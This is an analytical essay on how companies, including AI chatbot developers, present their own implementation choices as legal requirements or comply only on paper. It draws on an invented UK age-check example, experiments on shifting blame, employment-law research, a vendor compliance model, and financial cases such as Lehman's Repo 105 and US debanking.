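# How AI developers can use regulatory compliance to obscure their own design choices

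## What does it mean to use a rule to obscure a design choice?

Regulatory compliance is the work a company does to keep its products and conduct within the law. A bank does it when it drafts a loan agreement, a drug maker when it writes a label, and an AI developer when it decides which requests a chatbot will refuse. Rules seldom settle every detail of a product. Many require a result without specifying how to achieve it, so a company that obeys them still makes many decisions of its own. People outside the company see only the finished product and usually cannot tell which parts the law required, so they may credit or blame the law for something the company decided.

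A mandated constraint is something a rule requires or forbids. An implementation choice is a decision the rule leaves to the company, such as which of several lawful designs to build. Attribution means saying whether a product's behaviour comes from a rule, the company's choice or neither.

### Three forms of the problem

Misattribution means presenting an implementation choice as a legal requirement, whether knowingly or not. It often takes the form of "the law made us do it", the kind of claim in dispute between Apple and European regulators over Siri AI. A support agent who repeats a scripted explanation without knowing it's wrong is misattributing the choice, and so is an executive who knows better.

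A company can also hide a choice behind the fact that it complied. In creative compliance, it follows the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. *Compliant Subversion* (Hutt, 2017) describes how American police officers can do something similar by observing the *Miranda* rules on questioning suspects while using workarounds that subvert their purpose. Hutt writes about rights that judges protect, so the idea applies to company regulation only by analogy. In symbolic compliance, the company adopts policies, offices or documents that look like compliance but change little in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI inside companies. It finds that toolkits, guidelines and policies are more widely used, but that training is limited and employers' support is uneven. It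 recommends that regulation put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". These findings are consistent with symbolic compliance, but equally consistent with a sincere team that is understaffed.

Audit washing means using an audit to give an assurance that it is too narrow or weak to support. A company can do this even when the auditor's work was honest and competent, by presenting the certificate as the answer to a question the auditor didn't examine.

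### An invented example: the age check

Suppose a law requires an effective age check before a service shows sexual content. A chatbot developer picks face scans, keeps the images for 30 days, blocks all questions on sexual health, and tells users that this is "due to regulation".

The law is invented, but it closely resembles Part 5 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, which requires services that publish their own pornographic content to keep children from normally encountering it. The communications regulator Ofcom enforces the Act, and its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) explains how the duty applies, including to generative AI tools. Readers can therefore check the developer's decisions against a real text.

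The age check is mandated, but only for a product that shows the content in question. Under the British rules, a developer can stay outside Part 5 by making sure that its tool cannot generate pornography; a ban in the terms of service is not enough. Part 5 also excludes pornographic content that consists only of text. A developer that moved its sexual role-play from pictures to text would therefore escape the Part 5 duty, while children could read much the same material. Whether that is creative compliance is arguable, because Parliament deliberately exempted text in the Act, and nobody can show that a company defeated a rule's purpose without first establishing what that purpose was.

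The face scan is an implementation choice. Ofcom lists seven methods that could be effective enough, including credit card checks, photo-ID matching and checks through a mobile network or a bank, and lets the provider choose. The law doesn't accept a box that users tick to declare their age, and a provider that uses a listed method must still show that its whole process works in order to comply. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that face scans were the most commonly offered method across 32 services, but the average service offered three methods, so a developer that offers only face scans has chosen to do so.

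The developer also chose the 30-day retention period. Ofcom states that the Act does not require providers to record the result of any individual check, let alone the image behind it. In answers to the regulator, some services said that they deleted personal data immediately, and one pornography service said that its supplier held face images for up to an hour. A social media service said that it generally kept data for 72 hours and never beyond 30 days, while two others said that the scan ran on the user's own device and no image reached a server. These are the companies' own descriptions, and Ofcom does not certify each practice as lawful, but such different retention periods would be unlikely if the law required services to keep images for 30 days. Biometric Update's *Yoti responds to Ofcom's guidance on age checks for porn sites* reports that Yoti, an age-check company, objected that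 Ofcom lets sites run their own checks without requiring them to delete data. Yoti sells a competing service, but Ofcom's text supports its reading of the guidance on this point.

Data protection law also limits the developer's freedom here. *Age Assurance* (2026), a joint statement by Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, describes a model service that collects only what is strictly necessary to confirm a user's age. So the developer needs a reason to keep the images for 30 days. It could say that it keeps them to settle appeals, since data protection law entitles people to challenge a wrong result. That would be a reason for a choice, and an investigator could test it by checking whether staff ever open the stored images during an appeal. Some services instead let a user who fails one check try another method.

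The block on sexual health questions has the weakest connection to the law. Ofcom's *Guidance on content harmful to children* says that material with a medical or educational purpose, such as anatomical diagrams or sex education for children, does not meet the Act's definition of pornography. A written answer about contraception would fall outside the definition both because it is educational and because it is text. The developer's best reply is that Ofcom suggests keyword blockers as one way to stop an AI tool from generating pornography, and that a crude blocker will also catch medical vocabulary. This explains how the block came about but does not make it a requirement, because Ofcom also suggests classifiers that inspect the content itself, and the developer could have built one or tuned its word list.

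The notice's phrase "due to regulation" is true of the age check. The example service in Ofcom and the ICO's joint statement relies on a legal obligation as its ground for processing the data. But the phrase is false of the 30-day period and the blocked questions, and misleading about the face scan. The developer also chose how vague to make the notice. The example service tells users why it must check their age, what data it will collect and how long it will store the data, which takes perhaps three more sentences.

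Suppose the developer answers its critics with a certificate from a testing laboratory. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) separates technical accuracy, meaning how well a method judges age "under test lab conditions", from robustness, meaning how well it does so in actual use. A certificate of accuracy doesn't show whether a child can fool the scan at home with a photograph of a parent, and it doesn't cover the stored images or the blocked questions. Many of the services in Ofcom's 2026 report relied on outside testing or certification to show accuracy, which is reasonable for that purpose. Some certificates cover more, such as those from a data protection scheme approved by the ICO, so what a certificate shows depends on what the assessor examined.

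### Behaviour that nobody chose

Suppose the developer removes the block and the chatbot still declines to explain how a contraceptive coil works. This refusal is unintended behaviour, meaning behaviour that no rule requires and no developer chose. The model may have learned it from its training data, or training meant to discourage explicit content may have also made the model avoid related subjects.

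A patient investigator can find out who wrote each line of a bank form or drug label, and on whose advice, but a chatbot's answers have no author in that sense. The Oxford law professor Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, accepts that engineers often cannot say exactly why a particular input led to a particular output. They can still describe the training data, the error rates and the tests they ran. This complicates attribution, because "we don't know why it does that" may be true of a model but can also be a convenient excuse for a filter. An investigator with access can learn more by switching the filter off and asking again, or by putting the same questions to a version that the developer released before the law took effect.

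A behaviour can also have several causes. Ofcom suggests removing pornographic content from the training data as one safeguard. A developer that did this clumsily could remove medical material too, and the chatbot's health answers would then be worse partly because of the rule, partly because of the developer's method and partly by accident. If the developer measures unintended refusals and releases the model anyway, leaving them in is an implementation choice.

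### Concealment, uncertainty and over-compliance

The block on sexual health questions looks the same from outside whatever the developer's reason for it. The developer may know that the law permits the answers and use it as an excuse, which is deliberate concealment. Its lawyers may have read the rule and been unable to tell whether it permits the answers. Or the developer may have over-complied, restricting more than the rule requires, often because the rule is vague and the penalties are heavy.

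Under the British Act, a developer may well be honestly unsure what it must restrict. Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Act Parliamentary Petition Debate Briefing* (2025) argues that the Act does not clearly define what services should put behind an age check. The group campaigns for changes to the Act, and its complaint is weaker for sexual health than for subjects on which Ofcom, the regulator, has given less guidance. But even on sexual health, Ofcom warns that material outside the definition of pornography may still be inappropriate for some age groups, which could worry a cautious lawyer.

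Reports of over-compliance followed soon after the Act's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. Byline Times' *Age-Gated* (2025) described platforms that blocked posts about Gaza and Ukraine, and quoted the accusation that websites "over-implement" the law. Kelley (2026), in *Is the Online Safety Act censoring sexual health content?*, points to age checks on Reddit communities for sexual health and for survivors of sexual violence, although no part of the Act treats such educational material as harmful. Kelley blames cost, because platforms seldom pay for moderation that can tell health information from explicit material, so automated filters catch both. That is plausible, but Kelley relies largely on news reports and concedes that nobody has yet measured the Act's effect on sexual health information. Kelley also mentions a cause unrelated to the Act, the influence of international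 political shifts on platforms.

A developer that over-complies with a rule misattributes its choice only if it says the rule required it. If it tells users "we have chosen to be cautious here", it over-complies without misattributing anything. Ofcom leaves services free "as a commercial matter" to allow or prohibit content that is harmful to children, provided they meet their duties, though the Act also requires services to have particular regard to freedom of expression when they set safety policies.

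Whether a company hid its own choice behind a rule, was unsure what the rule required, or did more than it required depends on what its staff knew. Unless the developer kept a record of each choice, the evidence is in emails and legal advice that outsiders rarely see, so intent often can't be proved. Outsiders can still judge whether the developer or the rule was responsible for a product's behavior by asking whether the product could lawfully have behaved differently. The text of the rule, the regulator's guidance and other companies' conduct under the same rule all help answer that. Comparisons between companies need some care, because a company that behaves differently may be breaking the law, and companies that all behave the same way may have copied one overly cautious template.

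Cofone also suggests responding to "we can't tell you" by asking what, specifically, the disclosure would compromise. His main case is nH Predict, an AI tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but journalists at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. Whatever anyone intended, the target shows that managers decided how much weight the predictions would carry. No regulation served as the excuse in this case, but the same reasoning applies to cases where one does.

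### Why attribution matters

Users who believe the developer's notice will complain to the wrong party. Objections to age checks themselves should go to the legislature, but complaints about storing faces for a month should go to the developer and then to the data protection regulator. Only the developer can restore the missing health answers. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that participants frequently made health decisions based solely on what a chatbot told them, and that they worried about censorship of information on abortion and contraception in different states. The study does not prove that such censorship occurred, but a woman who is refused an answer cannot tell from the wording whether the refusal came from her state's law, the company's policy or a quirk of the model.

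Lawmakers who make the same mistake may repeal the wrong rule. A parliament that believed the notice might weaken the age check to bring back sexual health information, but the developer's filter would remain in place. Lawmakers may also keep a rule because of benefits that had other causes. British services that delete face images quickly do so mainly because of data protection law and their own decisions, since the duty to check ages sets no deletion deadline.

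In court, the question arises when a company uses the compliance defence, arguing that it is not liable because it did what a rule required or recommended. Suppose thieves steal the developer's stored images, some of them 20 days old. The developer can fairly say that the law made it check ages, but not that the law made it keep images of faces for 20 days. A judge who treats "the age check" as a single thing would excuse a decision that the developer was free to make differently. Overlooking the mandated part would be the opposite error, because the judge would then hold the developer responsible for checking ages at all.

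## Why would a company blame a rule or comply only on paper?

A developer that tells users it stores their face scans "due to regulation" may avoid complaints. If it can also show policies and certificates to a regulator or judge, it may avoid a fine or a lawsuit. It can end up doing either without a dishonest plan, since support staff may find that citing the law ends arguments, and managers may find that documents satisfy everyone who asks.

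### Moving the blame

Economists have used laboratory games to test whether people escape blame by handing a decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put Zurich students in groups of four and gave each group 20 points, worth three Swiss francs apiece. Player A could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair one of nine each for A and B and one each for the two receivers. A could also leave the choice to B, who couldn't refuse it. A receiver could then spend one point to take up to seven points from the other players, and Bartling and Fischbacher treated these deductions as a measure of blame.

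When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers deducted an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated the choice to B and B picked the same split, they deducted an average of 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. Many players seem to have expected this, since 56% of As delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't. Delegating also earned A the most, at 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a ten-round version, the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not start punishing them more.

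Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicts the punishments better than theories based on outcomes or intentions alone. It assigns responsibility according to how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result. Based on how people played, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved. Delegating raised it only to 40%, because 40% of the Bs who were given the choice were unfair, and B's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. On this measure, A bears about 2% of the responsibility. Receivers treated A more harshly than that, giving A a quarter of the two players' total punishment, and Bartling and Fischbacher point out that A could have secured the fair split and didn't.

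By the same measure, a company adds nothing to the probability of an outcome that a rule already makes certain, but it does raise the probability of an outcome that results from its own choice about how to implement the rule. A company that blames the rule for such a choice is asking users to treat it like a player who delegated the decision, even though it made the decision itself.

The experiment doesn't show that users would believe such a claim. B really did make the decision, the receivers knew it, and B was a person who profited from being unfair. Receivers could also take points away from B, which nobody can do to a regulation. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version in which A could let a computerised die make the choice, with a 40% chance of the unfair split. Receivers took 2.98 points from A after an unfair roll, against 4.64 when A chose the unfair split directly. A therefore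 escaped about a third of the punishment by using a die, and more than two-thirds by using a person. A regulator may be a better or worse scapegoat than a die or a person who profits, since its officials did choose the rule but don't share the company's profits.

An experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim, described by Bartling and Fischbacher, is closer to the case of a misleading notice. Chance sometimes imposed a bad outcome on a recipient, who couldn't tell whether chance or another player had caused it. The deciding players tended to use that uncertainty to conceal their own choices. A chatbot user who can't tell whether a refusal came from the law is in a similar position.

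Shifting blame can also backfire. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announce an unfair division of money. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily if the spokesperson made the announcement. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the spokesperson's style of delivery, so it may not apply to a written notice. None of these experiments tested a company's claim that regulation required its decision. They are better evidence that companies have a motive to make that claim than that it deflects blame.

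Some firms sell protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the McShane Group, a consultancy for companies in trouble, which advertised interim executives who would make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". Blaming a regulation costs less than hiring an interim executive to take the blame.

### When judges accept the paperwork

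A company that wants to avoid liability needs to persuade a regulator or a court, either of which can ask for proof. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what happens when that proof consists of the company's own policies and offices. According to her theory of legal endogeneity, organisations help determine the meaning of the laws that regulate them.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, explain the process using American employment law. The civil rights statutes banned discrimination but were ambiguous about what an employer had to do, and none explicitly required a particular internal structure. Employers responded by creating visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. As these spread, people came to equate them with compliance. Employment lawyers assured clients that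 the structures would protect them, then made the same argument in court. Most federal judges had held leadership roles in organisations and represented large ones as lawyers, so they knew this way of thinking. Eventually judges began to treat the existence of a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated.

Some of the structures did help. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which agreements that held employers accountable for concrete hiring or promotion goals increased the number of women and minority managers. Diversity training and networking programmes did little, so they were closer to symbolic compliance.

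In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned such structures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them, which meant inferring that there was no discrimination without examining whether the structures worked. Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's intent. Judges deferred more often in cases about intent than in cases about a hostile workplace, even though the Supreme Court had made grievance procedures legally relevant to hostile-workplace cases.

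Using the same data, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The link was stronger in opinions by liberal judges, so a political preference for employers is unlikely to explain it. But a judge who already found the employer convincing might cite its grievance procedure as one more reason, in which case the deference would not have caused the outcome. The opinions also cover only one area of law and stop in 1999.

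The theory may well apply to AI, since a judge can observe a model's training no better than an employer's motives. Deng and colleagues note that legal scholars later found the same pattern in privacy law, and suspect it is emerging in responsible AI work. But unlike the American statutes, which did not require the structures, the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Developers of those systems must therefore produce the documents, but they choose much of what they test and change before writing them. The theory also depends on the law being vague. When rules are precise, companies are more likely to turn to creative compliance, as they have in accounting.

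### A model of compliance on paper

Companies have reasons besides the courts to prefer visible compliance. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a mathematical model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* to explain why an AI vendor might produce the documents customers ask for and still do too little about harm.

The players in the model are a vendor and a customer. The vendor first chooses how open its system will be to inspection (auditability) and how much to spend on reducing harm (mitigation). The customer buys only if auditability meets a fixed minimum, such as a certification requirement, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. If the system causes harm, the regulator can penalise the vendor only when there is usable evidence, which becomes more likely as auditability and the customer's monitoring increase.

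The model represents independent audit capacity as a number that it adds to the vendor's exposure and that the vendor cannot reduce. It does not include an auditor as a player with its own motives.

The vendor meets the floor exactly. More openness would cost money and make penalties more likely without winning another sale. Mitigation benefits the vendor only by reducing the penalties it expects to pay, so the amount it chooses is

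e = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

where e is mitigation, λF the size of the penalty, k the cost of mitigation, H the exposure created by the vendor's openness and the customer's monitoring, and Δ independent audit capacity. Mitigation stops rising once it has eliminated the harm.

Switching costs make the problem worse. A customer that can't easily leave has less use for evidence of harm, so it monitors less. H then falls, and the vendor mitigates less. Burnat and Davidson call the outcome proxy compliance: the vendor satisfies the visible requirement while mitigating less than would be best for society. This happens in the model even though the customer can see how much mitigation the vendor has done, because the decision to buy depends only on the floor.

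In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm without mitigation, and the best outcome for society is to eliminate that risk. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces the risk only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero.

Proxy compliance disappears once independent audit capacity is high enough, whatever the switching costs. In the example, the threshold is 0.42, on a scale where the openness the floor requires contributes 0.18. The equation implies that, with the other numbers unchanged, a penalty about 3.3 times as large would also eliminate the harm without any independent audits. Mandatory incident reports and liability for actual harm also help, provided that the reports reach the regulator in usable form and the liability is enforceable.

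Burnat and Davidson chose the model's numbers for illustration, so the example shows that a vendor could rationally behave this way, but not how many do. The model also leaves out competition between vendors and the effect of reputation over time, either of which might reward real mitigation. Burnat and Davidson accept that an audit would add little to Δ if it were ceremonial or if the vendor had captured the auditor.

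### What people who work with AI report

Interviews suggest that auditors are often less independent than the model's remedy requires. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, recruited through their own networks. Participants said that companies tend to do the bare minimum for legal compliance and often see fines as an acceptable risk. Bonuses often depended on goals such as getting systems certified, which gave staff a reason to cut corners or even lie. Some external auditors discussed their findings with the company paying them before issuing the official report. However, only two of the 15 raised financial pressure on auditors, and the example participants gave was an information security certificate, not an AI one.

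One senior data analyst described how bias in a model becomes a management decision in fields such as finance and insurance. Analysts give senior leaders several options, usually about which data features the model should use, and the leaders choose mainly based on profit. If such a company later blamed a rule or the algorithm for the result, a record of that choice would contradict that claim.

For *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) held a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 to study how a development team reacts to the law. Eight staff at an AI startup discussed 14 requirements from the EU AI Act and rated the work each would involve by effort and impact. They valued logging because they already wanted it to trace errors customers reported. They rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high in effort and low in impact, partly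 because the formal risk process seemed to serve auditors more than their own work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers engage with a requirement when they think it helps users or improves the product, and treat it as box-ticking when they think it exists for outside checkers.

The workshop collected opinions from staff at one company, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. The company's products were not high-risk under the Act, so the staff were discussing duties that mostly did not yet apply to them. People may take documentation more seriously when a regulator can ask for it.

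The workshop also shows how people can credit a rule for a company's own decisions. The startup had already designed its product so that people review the AI's work, partly to create a "feeling of co-creation", and it maintained a security certification for business reasons. Its action plan under the AI Act includes documenting both. A customer who reads those documents could easily conclude that the startup did both because of the Act.

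Deng and colleagues' wider review found that many practitioners feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, largely because they lacked time and staff. In fields with existing privacy or discrimination law, such as finance and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

But the review also found that regulation helps responsible AI staff get money and support from their managers. These staff often present their work as necessary for operating in a regulated market. Some may overstate what the law requires, and so attribute their own choices to regulation in order to make a product safer.

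### Caution as a rival explanation

A company that restricts too much and cites the law may simply be afraid of a fine. Burnat and Davidson's equation allows for this too. If penalties and the chance of evidence are high enough, and eliminating all harm would cost more than it is worth, the company mitigates more than is best for society.

Some invented figures show how a vague rule can have this effect. Suppose a developer's lawyers see a 2% chance that a regulator will object to a chatbot's answers on sexual health, with a likely fine of £10 million. The expected cost is £200,000. If the answers bring in only £50,000, the developer is financially better off blocking them, even though its lawyers think they are almost certainly lawful. The developer would pay the whole fine, but most of the harm from blocking the answers falls on users. Clear guidance could reduce the risk of a fine to almost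 zero, making it worthwhile for the developer to provide the answers.

Companies respond to heavy enforcement. Martinez (2026), in *Purpose-Driven Compliance*, observes that organisations have almost uniformly adopted compliance programmes in areas with significant enforcement, such as bribery, money laundering and privacy. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance agreed in 2023 to pay over $4.3 billion in penalties, and reportedly spent more than $200 million on compliance in 2024. Penalties can lead to spending, but a company can spend heavily without imposing more restrictions than the law requires. Martinez criticises such compliance programmes for tolerating some misconduct and for following enforcers' priorities even where the company's main risks are different.

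Vagueness can also lead a company to do less. The EU AI Act provides for a simplified technical documentation template for small companies, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos report that it was still missing 18 months after the law was enacted. Small companies couldn't tell whether to write full documentation or wait. The same company may do too much in one area and too little in another, because blocking a topic is cheap and easy to show to a regulator, while testing a model for bias is expensive and outsiders can rarely check it.

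Regulators and legislators have their own reasons to leave rules vague. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, whom Bartling and Fischbacher cite, argued that legislators give agencies broad mandates partly to "avoid or at least disguise" their responsibility for the results. A regulator could shift blame to companies in the same way. If it published an exact list of what a chatbot may say, critics could blame it for the harmful answers it allowed and the useful ones it banned. Requiring only "appropriate" measures shifts that blame to the company. Broad rules also make sense because technology changes quickly and companies know their own products best.

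The delegation experiment fits this situation better than it fits misattribution, because the regulator really has delegated a decision to the company. The regulator is in A's position and the company is in B's, and B received most of the punishment. So even a company that wrongly says the law required its decision has a fair complaint against whoever left the rule vague.

An investigator can sometimes tell caution from an excuse by asking which option carried less legal risk. Blocking answers on sexual health reduces a developer's risk under the Online Safety Act, so caution could explain it. Storing face images for 30 days increases the developer's risk under data protection law, so legal caution is a poor explanation unless the developer needs the images for appeals. The investigator can also check what the developer does after the regulator clarifies that the rule allows these answers.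 A developer that was only being cautious should unblock them, unless changing the filter costs more than the answers are worth to it.

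## What has happened in finance?

Accounting and banking rules are detailed, and companies have had decades to learn how to work around them. Lehman Brothers designed loans to fit an accounting rule's definition of a sale. Large American banks blamed their closing of customers' accounts on pressure from supervisors, and a supervisor then pointed to the banks' own policies. Lenders that use algorithms can tick a reason on an official form that isn't why the algorithm refused the loan.

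### Building a company to fit the definition

Doreen McBarnet, a professor of socio-legal studies at Oxford, spent about 25 years interviewing lawyers, accountants, bankers and regulators about how businesses respond to rules. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), she argues that creative compliance happens because the wording of any rule leaves room for argument, and because some companies and their advisers treat the law as "a material to be worked on" rather than a policy to follow.

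One of her examples is the "orphan subsidiary", which well-known British companies used in the 1980s to keep debts and losses out of their accounts. The law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries in its group accounts. It defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. A parent could set up a new company with two equal classes of shares, keep one class and place the other with its bank. The parent and the bank each held half the equity and appointed half the directors, so the new company was not legally a subsidiary. But the parent's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's, so the parent still controlled every decision.

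In 1981, prosecutors successfully prosecuted directors of a company called Argyll for including in their group accounts a business that they controlled in practice but had not yet fully acquired. Other companies then used the case as a further argument for leaving out orphan subsidiaries, claiming that the law gave directors no alternative. This is misattribution, because although the law may well have forbidden directors to include a company with that structure, the directors had chosen the structure.

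Parliament replaced the definition of a subsidiary in 1989 with a broader one based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded by setting up joint ventures owned half and half. Each partner claimed that neither was in control, so the venture's debts appeared in neither partner's accounts. The panel that enforced accounting rules could reject accounts that followed every specific rule but failed to give "a true and fair view". As of 2001, it had never used that power against creative compliance. McBarnet found that regulators feared losing in court, and that companies could attack such broad powers as arbitrary and retrospective. She accepts that the uncertainty these powers create is a concern, but adds that regulators adopted broad principles because companies had abused the specific rules.

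Her later paper, *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (2010), applies the argument to the 2008 banking crisis. McBarnet argues that much of the complexity of banks' products came from legal work meant to avoid rules on capital, tax and disclosure. Bankers often said they hadn't understood how risky these products were, but she replies that the people doing the legal work knew its purpose. One banking lawyer told her that after traders had found a profitable idea and priced it, the next question was "what legal hurdles are there?" In a 2003 analysis of new American accounting rules, a bank looked for an "aggressive (but not manifestly unreasonable)" way to measure who bore a venture's risks, so that nobody would have to put the venture on their books.

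The interviews are good evidence that some banks avoided rules deliberately, but weaker evidence of how far this caused the crisis, since McBarnet quotes a few anonymous lawyers and leaves the economics aside. Defenders of these products argue that removing a risk from a bank's accounts is accurate when the bank really has passed it to someone else.

McBarnet also explains why companies pay for legal opinions on such devices. If a court later rejects the device, the company can show it relied on a legal argument, which helps protect it from an accusation of fraud. She calls this "fraud insurance".

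### How Lehman Brothers booked loans as sales

Lehman Brothers, then one of the largest American investment banks, went bankrupt in September 2008. The court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine what had happened. He found that Lehman had used a device it called Repo 105 to make its debts look smaller at the end of each quarter.

In an ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank exchanges securities for cash and agrees to buy them back soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. This is effectively a short-term loan with the securities as collateral. The bank accounts for it that way, keeping the securities on its balance sheet and recording its duty to repay as a debt. At the time, lenders typically wanted securities worth about 2% more than the cash.

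An American accounting standard, SFAS 140, required a company to record a transfer of assets as a sale if it gave up control of them. A company that had agreed to buy the securities back was normally treated as keeping control, provided it held enough cash throughout to buy replacements if the other party failed to return them. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 it received, and reasoned that it had given up control because $100 was too little to replace them. Valukas explained, in a passage quoted by Institutional Investor, that this margin allowed Lehman to treat the transfers as sales. A version for shares, Repo 108, used a margin of at least 8%.

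Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and $5 billion of shareholders' capital, so its assets are 20 times its capital. It raises $10 billion through Repo 105. It records this as a sale, so its balance sheet shows fewer securities and more cash, but no new debt. It uses the cash to pay off $10 billion of other debts. Its reported assets are now $90 billion, or 18 times its capital. A week or so later, after the quarter has ended, it borrows the money to buy the securities back, and the ratio returns to 20.

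Lehman did this on a large scale while investors and rating agencies were pressing banks to reduce this ratio, known as leverage. It reported "net" leverage, which leaves out certain assets.

| End of quarter | Removed through Repo 105 and 108 | Net leverage reported | Net leverage without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
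| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

In its working papers, Lehman's auditor, Ernst & Young, defined a change of 0.1 in net leverage as usually large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. Repo 105 changed Lehman's net leverage by at least 17 times that much.

To book a sale under SFAS 140, Lehman also needed a legal opinion that the transfer was a "true sale". It couldn't find an American law firm that would give one under American law, but the London firm Linklaters gave one under English law to Lehman's European subsidiary. Lehman's American businesses then sent their securities to London so that the subsidiary could carry out the transactions for them.

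According to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*, there was no suggestion that Linklaters had acted in conflict with British law. The firm's opinion may have been entirely correct, but it addressed how English law would classify a transfer, which is a much narrower question than whether Lehman's accounts gave investors an accurate picture.

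Some former employees told Valukas that the transactions served an ordinary purpose, which was to give Lehman short-term funding. But Lehman could have raised money more cheaply with ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same lenders. These employees also acknowledged that the overall aim was to meet balance-sheet targets. Emails from the time support this. Bart McDade, who later became Lehman's president, called Repo 105 "another drug we r on". A manager wrote that "cost is irrelevant" when trying to remove another $2 billion from the balance sheet near the end of one quarter.

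Lehman also had internal rules on how much Repo 105 it could use. One required staff to keep using it throughout the month, at about 80% of the month-end amount, and another capped the month-end amount at 120% of the daily average. A former financial controller said the rules were meant to ensure "a legitimate business purpose". Lehman didn't follow them, and in early 2008 its use of Repo 105 reached about twice its overall limit of $25 billion. Valukas saw no reason for the rules except to keep the transactions from attracting attention.

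Lehman never told investors about any of this. It stated in its accounts that it treated repos as loans. Its finance chief, Erin Callan, told analysts that the bank was reducing leverage by selling hard-to-trade assets, and didn't mention Repo 105.

Valukas thought Lehman's accounts could be misleading whether or not Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140, so he did not decide whether it did. He concluded that there was enough evidence to bring claims against four senior executives and a malpractice claim against Ernst & Young, but he did not find that any of them was liable.

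Lehman's best defence on the accounting would be that, under SFAS 140, a company "shall" record such a transfer as a sale. Even if the standard left Lehman no choice about that, it didn't require Lehman to hand over an extra $5 of bonds, send American securities to London or time the transactions for the end of the quarter. Lehman's staff believed that by late 2007 no rival bank still used a similar device. Valukas didn't verify this, but if true, it is further evidence that Lehman had a choice.

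### Who decided to close the accounts?

Debanking means closing or refusing a bank account because of the customer's politics, religion or lawful line of business. Cryptocurrency companies, gun sellers and others have complained of it in the United States. Banks have blamed their supervisors, who can influence a bank without issuing a rule. For years examiners assessed "reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity about a customer would harm the bank. If an examiner repeatedly asks why a bank serves a crypto exchange, the bank may close the account because that is the easiest way to end the questions, even though the examiner never ordered it to.

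The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, reviewed the nine largest of them after a presidential order in August 2025. In preliminary findings published that December, the OCC (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had public and internal policies that restricted certain industries or required extra approval before serving them. The industries included Arctic oil, coal, firearms, private prisons, payday lending, tobacco, adult entertainment and crypto. Many of the restrictions were based mainly on how serving the industry might look to the public. One bank restricted industries whose activities, "while not illegal", were contrary to its values.

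These findings cover written policies. The OCC was still assessing how banks had applied them, and it counts extra review as a restriction, so a policy on its list didn't necessarily cause any customer to lose an account. The evidence also varies by industry. Several banks had announced their limits on Arctic oil and coal in their own environmental reports, which makes it hard to blame an examiner for those limits. For crypto, the banks often cited the risk of financial crime, which the law does require them to manage.

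The OCC's report did not examine whether the OCC and other agencies had pressed banks to limit services to industries such as crypto, as the ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, noted. The association has an obvious interest in making that point, but a law firm's analysis, Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation* (2025), similarly observed that the banks' restrictions appeared consistent with the criteria that OCC examiners had previously used to assess reputation risk. If so, both accounts could be true, because the banks may have written the policies themselves to satisfy their examiners.

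Outsiders can't easily find out how much regulators influenced a bank's decision, because the most useful documents are secret. American regulators treat examination reports, ratings and letters to banks as confidential supervisory information. It belongs to the regulator even when it is in the bank's own files, and a bank generally needs permission to disclose it. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts records of bank examinations. The secrecy is meant to prevent leaked warnings from causing bank runs and to encourage banks to be frank with examiners. A separate law forbids a bank to tell customers it has reported them for suspicious activity, so a bank that closes an account after such a report can't give the customer the full reason.

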